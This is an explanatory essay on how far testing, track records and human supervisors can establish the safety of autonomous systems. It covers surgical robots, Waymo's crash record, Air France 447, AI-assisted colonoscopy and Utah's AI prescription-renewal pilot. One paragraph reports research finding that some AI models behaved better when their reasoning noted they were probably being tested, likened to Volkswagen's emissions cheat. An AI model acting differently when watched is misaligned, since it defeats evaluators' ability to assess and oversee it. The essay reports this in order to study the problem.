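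The right standard depends on which injuries and patients it covers. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* puts major injuries at 0.1% of planned keyhole operations and 0.3% of emergency ones, and excluding a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 operations. Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, studied older US patients and counted only injuries that needed surgical reconstruction. The rate was 0.23% after ordinary keyhole surgery and 0.72% when surgeons used a robot, possibly because many were still learning to use it. An autonomous robot could meet a 0.72% standard by completing about 415 operations without such an injury, and still be three times as dangerous as ordinary keyhole surgery.

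Good systems can easily fail such a test. A robot with an injury rate of 0.15%, half the limit, would have only a 22% chance of completing 1,000 operations without an injury. After one injury, testers would need about 1,600 operations in total to exclude a rate above 0.3%.

Surgeons have the same difficulty with their own methods. Burns and colleagues found two studies that compared the critical view of safety with other techniques, but injuries were too rare in both to reveal a difference. Surgeons use the critical view anyway, largely because they understand how a surgeon can mistake one duct for another.

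### Failures too rare to test for

For large airliners, regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure of a system in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without such a failure to exclude a higher rate. A fleet of 2,500 aircraft flying day and night would take about 137 years to fly that many hours.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded that testing could not establish the low failure rates that life-critical software requires. If a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers running ten copies continuously would wait more than 114,000 years, on average, for the first failure.

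They also examined a shortcut, in which engineers measure how fast the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs and then extrapolate. Using data on six programs, they estimated that the last bug that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion after also considering other evidence, including backup systems and good engineering practice. Even combined, all this evidence fell far short of what some applications required. They argued that people could then reject the system, use it with limited confidence, or set a weaker requirement and openly defend it as an acceptable risk.

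In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they complained that some people had used the paper's argument to defend existing practice. These people reasoned that if nobody can demonstrate the required rate, regulators are right not to ask for a demonstration. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate far more testing, but a billion simulated hours are convincing only if the simulator and the program that checks each result are trustworthy.

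The same arithmetic applies to cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse than human drivers. If they were 20% safer, showing this reliably would take 11 billion miles. A hundred test cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour would need about 500 years to cover that distance.

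A participant in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* questions the assumption of only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. That is correct, but a fleet of that size would already be in general use, so everyone else on the road would be part of the test. Kalra and Paddock accepted that some uncertainty would remain when driverless cars went on sale. They recommended pilot studies beforehand and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in.

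### What engineers use besides testing

Aircraft engineers estimate very low failure rates by combining higher rates that they can measure. They begin by asking what would happen if each part broke, jammed or sent a false reading, and how often each failure is likely to happen.

They then add independent backups where a failure would be dangerous. If each of two pumps has a one-in-100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This holds only if the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli thought independence was a reasonable assumption for hardware failures when the parts have separate power supplies and casings.

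Separately written versions of a program may not fail independently, because different programmers can make similar mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 such versions of one program on a million inputs each. Different versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Testing can easily miss a smaller overlap. If their failures are independent, two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure.

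Engineers can also use a monitor, a small program that stops the main system when it crosses a limit. Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby showed how much this can help. Suppose the main system fails once in 10,000 uses, and engineers are 99% sure that the monitor contains no fault. The chance that both fail on a given use is then at most about one in a million. To be that sure, engineers have to read the monitor's code or prove it correct, which is practical only if the program is small.

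A monitor can guard only against dangers that engineers can define. A simple rule is enough to stop a surgical robot that presses too hard, but not to identify the bile duct. No system is dependable in every respect, so the National Research Council asked developers in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) to state explicitly what a system will do and under what conditions.

All three methods depend on knowing how something works. Engineers can apply them to a robot's motors, cameras and power supply, but a neural network has no parts with known ways of failing, so they have to rely much more on its track record to assess its judgement.

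### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars have by far the longest such record. Waymo, a taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, reports that its cars covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in five US metropolitan areas. It compares their crashes with those of people driving in the same places:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
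|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row corresponds to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

The human figures come from police reports and official mileage estimates. Waymo leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because people do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police. It counts its own cars' crashes regardless of fault.

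Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics think it is unfair to compare Waymo's new cars, which are full of sensors, with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think the comparison mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Two findings count against this. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent models with human drivers, and 92% fewer than cars in general. The reduction in injury crashes was also larger at junctions (96%) than for the rear-end crashes that emergency braking mainly prevents (48%).

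An independent study supports the main result but finds a smaller difference. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that US insurers fund, examined the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, over about 50 million miles. The reduction in all crashes was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their mileage. Its president said the federal reporting system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

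Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to compare deaths separately. Its total is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that figure assumed no deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another car. The Waymo car may not have been to blame, but the human death rate includes such cases too. Even if this were the only death, the distance needed would rise to about 435 million miles.

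### Stopped school buses and dead traffic lights

The cars have done worse in some unusual situations. In late 2025 the Austin school district reported about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo changed its software, but the district then reported more cases.

In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that the staff could not keep up, and cars stood still in the road, blocking traffic.

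Such events hardly affect the crash figures. The Verge Today (2026) reports that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and notes that such delays rarely appear in the data companies must give the government. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon safety researcher, argues that summary figures can serve as publicity and make these cases seem less important.

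Even with these failures, the reduction in injuries is large, and an independent group has confirmed it. But the failures show that a system can be much safer than people on average and still make mistakes that few people would make. The record also reflects the cars and their remote staff working together, so it is not evidence of how the cars would perform alone.

### When the past record stops being a guide

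The rule of three assumes that future trials will resemble past ones. None of Waymo's five areas gets much snow, so its record is little evidence about a winter in Chicago. Knowing how the system works would help engineers predict which changes matter and test those first. In May 2026 Waymo suspended its motorway service to improve how its cars handled construction sites. The federal data showed no crashes of that kind in Phoenix, so somebody had identified the danger without waiting for a crash in that city.

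The rule also assumes that the system stays the same. Strictly, an updated model needs a new record. If a manufacturer updated a surgical robot every 200 operations, each version's record could rule out only failure rates above about 1.5%, even if that version never failed. Waymo's figures combine many versions of its software, which is reasonable for measuring the service's effect so far but provides weaker evidence about the latest version. In ordinary software, engineers can sometimes show that a change affects only one function, so the old record still counts for the rest. They can seldom show this for a neural network, because retraining may alter all of it.

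Copies of a system can also fail together. A thousand surgeons are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same day, but Waymo has nearly 4,000 cars running similar software and relying on the same remote staff. Copies also make a track record look like more evidence than it is. A thousand operations in one operating theatre are closer to one test of its lighting than to a thousand. Understanding how the system works can reveal a shared fault, but engineers still have to remove it or add a backup that works differently.

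Finally, a system may behave differently during tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. No number of official tests would have exposed the difference, but researchers found it by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, without knowing how the software worked.

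AI systems could also behave better in tests than in real use, without anyone intending it. In 2025 OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research found that some models behaved better when they wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Testers can make tests harder to distinguish from real use, or rely on records of real use, as the Volkswagen researchers did. Neither method would expose a model that misbehaves only in a rare situation that has not yet arisen. To detect such a model, people would need to know what inside it determines its behaviour. The problem is less serious for SRT-H, which learned only to imitate surgical movements, than for a general model trained on text about how people test AI.

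## Whether a supervising expert makes the machine safer, and whether the expertise lasts

Hospitals and airlines often rely on a trained person to catch failures that testing missed. That person has to notice the failure, work out what to do and still have the skill to do it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation makes all three harder.

### Bainbridge's argument

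Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. She observed that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to people. The operator ends up with an odd assortment of work that includes the hardest cases.

An operator who takes over in a crisis needs skills that the job no longer exercises. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. After a long period of only watching, an expert may perform like a beginner. Yet when she has to take over, something has usually gone wrong with the plant, so she needs to be better than average. She also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but an operator responding to a sudden alarm doesn't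 have that time.

Watching for rare failures is difficult. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happens on it. An alarm can detect failures instead, but then someone must notice when the alarm itself fails. Some managers made operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

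The operator's task is even harder if the computer decides better and faster than she does. She cannot check each decision in time, so she can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene. She also warned that future operators would lack the experience that operators of her day had gained by running plants manually.

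The argument applies more to some machines than to others. Bainbridge thought that a plant that can shut down simply and cheaply should do so automatically, and that failures lasting only seconds need an automatic response. People matter most when the process has to continue and there is some time to think, as in an aircraft. Surgery is similar, because the patient may go on bleeding after a robot stops moving.

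### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, describes what happened next.

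The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. It then stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to provide enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it, and the one flying kept pulling back on the stick. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was already falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea less than three minutes later, killing everyone on board.

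The original fault was minor. Each airspeed display was wrong for about a minute at most, and the standard procedure was to hold a suitable nose angle and engine thrust. The BEA concluded that the crew probably never understood that they had lost only their airspeed readings.

Much of this fits Bainbridge's argument. The automation handled the easy part of the flight, then returned control to two surprised pilots at the first difficulty. The copilot at the controls had flown 61 hours in the previous 30 days but made only one landing.

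However, the BEA found that the copilots had never trained at high altitude in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed, not that they had lost a skill they once had. The aircraft's design also made the problem worse. The crew got no clear message that the airspeed readings disagreed. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the wing-angle readings as invalid. When the copilot did lower the nose, the readings became valid and the warning restarted, as if he had done the wrong thing.

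The crash is also poor evidence that people should supervise less. An autopilot that held the nose angle and thrust steady for a minute would probably have prevented the crash, but engineers had designed this one to disconnect.

### Experts with and without AI

The largest trial of medical experts working with AI is MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening programme to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI marked suspicious areas and estimated each woman's risk, and most low-risk scans then went to only one radiologist. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of such studies, reports that radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI and had 44% fewer scans to read. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common in the AI group, so the lighter workload did not seem to make radiologists miss more tumours.

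Trials of colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, have given more mixed results. The AI draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of such a system. It helped those who had done fewer than 1,000 colonoscopies but made no clear difference to the others. A randomised trial of 1,373 people, reported in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, likewise found no gain in the detection of adenomas (growths that can become cancer) where doctors already found them in more than half of patients. But *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals in which doctors of every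 skill level found more adenomas with AI.

AI has helped less with open-ended diagnosis. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors difficult written cases and let half use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference material. Experts marked the doctors' reasoning without knowing who had used GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored barely higher than the others, though GPT-4 alone scored much higher than either group.

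| Task | Measure | Experts alone | Experts with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening (MASAI) | Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 | Not tested |
| Colonoscopy, less experienced doctors (Pedersen and colleagues) | Procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 mm | 31.9% | 39.5% | Not possible |
| Colonoscopy, experienced doctors (Pedersen and colleagues) | Procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 mm | 28.3% | 26.7% | Not possible |
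| Written cases (Goh and colleagues) | Median score for reasoning | 74% | 76% | 92% |

Later work has been somewhat more favourable to doctors who use AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a second randomised trial, in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient care tasks. It also cites work suggesting larger benefits for doctors trained in AI.

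These trials mostly test whether AI helps the expert. To learn whether the expert makes the AI safer, researchers have to compare the AI alone with the AI and expert together, and MASAI did not do this. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments, most of them outside medicine, that had measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

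### When the combination wins

Arithmetic helps to explain this pattern. Take 1,000 scans, of which an AI system reads 900 correctly and a radiologist working alone reads 800. Suppose that she is right about 60 of the 100 scans that the system gets wrong. She must then be wrong about 160 of the 900 that it gets right. If she sees its answer before deciding, the number they get right together is

900 + (errors of the system that she corrects) − (correct answers that she overrules).

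If the expert always accepts the machine's answer, they get 900 right. If she always keeps her own, they get 800. If she keeps her own in half of the disagreements, regardless of who is right, she corrects 30 of the machine's errors but overrules 80 of its correct answers, so they get 850. They would get 960 if she could always tell which of them was right.

She therefore needs to know both her field and when to keep to her own answer. For the pair to beat the system alone, she has to be at least 2.7 times as likely to keep to her answer when it is right as when it is wrong (160 ÷ 60). The pair becomes less accurate if automation bias leads her to correct fewer of the system's errors, or if excessive suspicion leads her to overrule more of its correct answers. A general warning not to trust AI may reduce the bias but increase the suspicion.

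As AI improves, a supervising expert has fewer errors to catch and more chances to overrule a correct answer by mistake, so it becomes harder for her to improve the results. She may still help a lot if her mistakes are very different from the machine's, or if she has information it lacks, such as what the patient wants.

Sánchez suggests that advice helps most when it is easy to check. A doctor can look inside the box on the colonoscopy screen and see almost at once whether it contains a polyp, but checking a suggested diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making it. This would explain why doctors gained so little from GPT-4, but Goh and colleagues did not test the explanation.

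### Following bad advice and missing good advice

Experiments with deliberately wrong advice show how strong automation bias can be. Sánchez describes one in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. Real systems are wrong far less often, and no patient depended on the answers in the experiment.

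People may also miss what the machine fails to mark. Ten British breast-screening readers read 60 examinations with and without AI. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI failed to mark was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The researchers had filled the test with difficult cases, so the figures do not apply to ordinary screening, but they suggest that some readers treated the absence of a mark as a sign that the scan was normal.

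Doctors who have been taught about AI can still be misled by its errors. In a randomised trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult a language model on six cases. For half the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in the model's advice on three of the cases. These doctors reasoned less accurately than the other half, who received good advice throughout. No group worked without the model, so we don't know whether the misled doctors would have done better without it. The trial also had no group without the course, so the course may have helped somewhat.

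People also defer to human experts in this way. In another experiment, the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or from a human expert. A senior doctor who checks a machine's work may therefore be misled much as she would be when checking a colleague's.

Evidence from real clinics is less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which some patients talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The researchers could not tell from the doctors' notes which patients had used it. This is evidence against doctors copying the chatbot's output wholesale, but the chatbot may have influenced them in ways their notes did not show.

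Doctors also stop responding to good advice when there is too much of it. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* reports on 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 49.9% of each day's first three procedures but only 39.9% of later ones. Without AI, the rate stayed at about 40% all day.

In some cases, a supervisor at the controls may make a machine less safe. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a handbook for medical device regulation, gives the example of an eye surgery robot that works faster and more precisely than a person can follow. It suggests that experts should oversee such a robot by regularly reviewing the results of its operations. These reviews protect later patients from a repeated fault, but not the patient being operated on when it first occurs.

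### Whether doctors lose their skill

A supervisor who judges AI well today may judge it less well after years of relying on it. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The main comparison used only colonoscopies done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

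Marcin Romańczyk, who led the work with Budzyń, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected doctors had come to rely too much on AI. The fall appeared at all four centres and persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The later patients also included more men, which should have raised the rate because men have more adenomas.

The study still cannot show that AI caused the fall, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never got the system, and something else that changed that winter could be responsible. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or doctors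 may have hurried; the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also warned against blaming AI alone.

Another reason for doubt is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI, down from 28.4% before they had any AI. If they had lost only unaided skill, one might expect the AI to make up for it. This suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed, although the doctors may instead have become less attentive both with and without AI, with the AI making up only part of the difference.

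Two longer studies did not find the same effect. In Norway, Pedersen and colleagues took the AI away after each doctor had used it for 69 to 312 colonoscopies. The experienced doctors then found polyps in 27.2% of procedures, compared with 28.3% at the start. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 31%, so a modest loss of skill is possible. In Japan, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, 2025) followed one centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, detection without AI did not fall, and the doctors who were already good at detection improved. Some of the AI system's developers took part in that study, and doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

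Neither study repeats the Polish one exactly. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that people may pay less attention while they are used to having help, and that their attention recovers once the help is gone. That would be a change of habit more than a loss of skill, but it would still matter to a patient who came on a day when the system was off.

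### Pilots and programmers

In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gradually took away the automation. Even the pilots who said they seldom practised could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a moving map, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Those who usually followed the flight closely while the automation was on did better at these tasks.

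Hand skills depend partly on recent practice. In 2016 Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Recent practice and training predicted their precision better than total experience did. The pilots being compared already had different jobs, such as long-haul and short-haul flying, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

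People who learn with AI may never acquire the skill. In 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published a randomised experiment with 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, who had to learn an unfamiliar library. Half could use an AI assistant. On a later test without AI, this group averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had worked by hand. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill a programmer needs to supervise AI. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time on average.

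People who asked the assistant to explain ideas tended to do well on the test, while those who had it write or fix the code mostly did badly. Shen and Tamkin did not assign people to these ways of working, so people who already learned well may have been more likely to ask for explanations. The test also came straight after the task, so it measured what people had learned in about an hour, not how a career of working with AI would affect them.

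### If the machine is always available

One reply is that lost skills matter little if the machine is reliable and always available. Few people can now navigate by the stars or work out a square root by hand, and hardly anyone is worse off. Doctors who stopped practising an obsolete skill could spend that time with patients.

The Polish figures suggest that this reply depends on how often doctors use AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection of adenomas by 8.1 percentage points. If AI also lowered unaided detection by 6 points, patients as a whole would benefit as long as doctors used it in more than about 43% of colonoscopies, since 8.1 × 0.43 is roughly 6 × 0.57. The benefit of a system that worked nearly all the time would easily outweigh the lost skill.

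However, Budzyń and colleagues point out that using AI may already have made the doctors in those trials' comparison groups worse at working without it. If so, the trials overstate how much better doctors are with AI than they were before they ever used it. In the extreme case, AI would only return doctors to their original performance, and patients would be no better off even if it were always available.

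The reply also assumes that outages are rare and do not affect everyone at once. A cyberattack can shut down a hospital's systems, and all its doctors would then need their old skills on the same day. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s but brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy could disrupt GPS.

Finally, it assumes that nobody needs the skill for anything else. Surgeons who no longer operate would find it hard to judge whether a new robot operates well, or to train the next one by demonstration. Only some surgeons would need to stay in practice for this, and Heidari and Mohseni ask only that the community as a whole retain the capability. A few expert centres could preserve it, but they could not take over every operation if the robots failed.

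### Keeping skills alive

Bainbridge's first suggestion was to let operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift. If managers found this laughable, she said, they must provide simulators. She thought a crude simulator was enough for learning how a process behaves, but only a realistic one could teach fast, accurate reactions. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she wanted training to teach general strategies more than set responses. After Air France 447, the BEA recommended compulsory, regular practice in flying by hand near a stall and recovering from one, including at high altitude.

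Practice in a simulator can fail to prepare people for surprises. In 2013 Casner and colleagues had 18 airline pilots face emergencies such as a stall. The pilots responded quickly and correctly when the emergencies came in the form familiar from training, but more slowly and much less consistently when they came unexpectedly. More varied practice seems to help. In 2018 Annemarie Landman and colleagues trained 20 pilots, half with predictable exercises and half with unpredictable ones, and those given unpredictable exercises coped better with a new surprise. The experiment was small and tested the pilots soon after training, so it provides little evidence of how long the benefit lasts.

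The evidence on whether regular work without AI preserves skill is contradictory. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their colonoscopies in the second period without AI, which amounted to regular manual practice, but their detection rate still fell. In Japan, half the rooms had no AI, and the detection rate did not fall. If AI caused the decline in Poland, switching it off on some days is not enough, and doctors may also need feedback on what they miss when they work without it.

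If AI raises detection by 8 percentage points and a hospital switches it off for one colonoscopy in ten so that doctors can practise, they will miss adenomas in about eight more patients out of every 1,000. A hospital can avoid this by having doctors search recorded colonoscopies without AI, or record their own findings before the system shows its marks. Simulators let pilots practise without putting passengers at risk, but surgeons have fewer realistic ones.

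Trainees are a harder case because they have no earlier skill to maintain. In Norway, the less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but after it was removed, their results were about the same as before, adjusted for the mix of patients, so the AI had helped them without teaching them much. Medical schools could require trainees to reach a set standard alone before they use AI, which would at least give them a skill to maintain. None of these studies followed trainees long enough to show whether a skill learned this way would last through years of working with AI.

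## What oversight of such systems would require

Utah is testing whether a state can safely withdraw doctors' supervision from a routine medical task, renewing prescriptions. Since January 2026, an AI service called Doctronic has handled renewal requests for drugs that treat chronic conditions such as asthma and diabetes. Officials, doctors and the company have argued publicly about who should check the AI, how often, and who is responsible for its mistakes.

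### How Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

Only licensed professionals may prescribe in the United States, but a 2024 law lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agree with a company to stop enforcing particular state rules for a limited time. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the state and the company signed in October 2025, sets the terms for Doctronic. As long as the company follows the agreed procedures, the state's licensing division will not act against it for unlicensed practice. The division also will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a prescription the AI renews. Patients can still sue. The agreement lasts 12 months, and the state may extend it once, for up to 12 more.

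A request goes through four steps:

1. The patient proves her identity through an outside service and photographs her pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software reads the photograph and compares it with Surescripts, a national pharmacy database. If the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over.
3. The chatbot asks what the medicine is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
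4. The system compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It then either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a doctor.

The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a doctor. The system may not start a treatment or change a dose, and its list of about 190 drugs excludes controlled substances and injections. Each renewal costs $4, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

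In its application, Doctronic cited a company study in which its treatment plans agreed with doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. The system and the doctors put the same diagnosis first in only 81% of cases, so in at least 18% they agreed on the treatment but disagreed on the leading diagnosis. Renewing a prescription requires finding out whether anything has changed since a doctor chose the drug. The study included no renewals and did not test this.

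Under the plan, a doctor reviews every prescription renewal for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, doctors review every renewal afterwards. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month, although some news reports describe this last stage as fully automatic. By the rule of three, even 250 patients without a serious error would rule out only a serious error rate above 1.2%.

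TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives percentages from the first five months. They work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

| What the system did | Requests | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 720 | 655 | 65 (wanted more information, such as a laboratory result) |
| Passed the request to a doctor | 280 | 193 | 87 (thought the system too cautious) |

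The 65 renewals may not have been dangerous. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk". But if the system had worked alone, it would have issued about one in eleven of its approvals without information a doctor wanted. The true figure could be higher, because the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors and relied on what the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss anything the patient had left out. The state has started an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

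### Why the medical board wanted the pilot stopped

The Associated Press reported in July that the board overseeing the pilot has five members, all AI specialists and none of them doctors. The state's medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. In April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued in their letter that every renewal is a clinical decision, because the dose may need adjusting, or the patient may have developed side effects or started a drug that interacts with the old one (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Alan Smith, a family doctor who chairs the licensing board, told the Associated Press that patients' circumstances have often changed when he sees them after six months. A blood thinner that was safe can become dangerous if the patient has since developed a stomach ulcer.

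The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a doctor was still approving every renewal, that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could cancel the pilot if it proved unsafe.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicine is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, and notes that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It also argues that ordinary renewals get less scrutiny than the medical board's letter suggests. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of them with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist can provide an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation.

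It is fair to compare the machine with the care people actually get, but the Office conceded that its comparison was incomplete. A pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may remember her. Doctronic's patients have chronic conditions, for which past test results matter most, yet the company does not have to obtain their full medical records. The Office considered requiring full records but recommended only that the company encourage patients to share them, because a requirement would shut out many people without a regular doctor. The estimate of 125,000 deaths also includes people who stop taking their medicine for reasons that easier renewals would not change, such as side effects.

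The original drug list supports the medical board's complaint that the state should have consulted the board. The list included flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats that raised the death rate among heart attack patients in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Renewing a flecainide prescription may therefore endanger a patient who has had a heart attack since it was last written. Clinical experts reviewed the list before launch and had some other drugs removed, but flecainide stayed. The Office proposed removing it after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly raised concerns about the list. The state has since dropped two drugs, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

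In October 2026 doctors were still approving every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). That month Utah announced three more medical pilots. In one, an app from Nolla Health examines photographs of a patient's face and prescribes acne creams, including to people who have never had such creams before. Nolla met the medical board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

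### What good oversight needs, and what it costs

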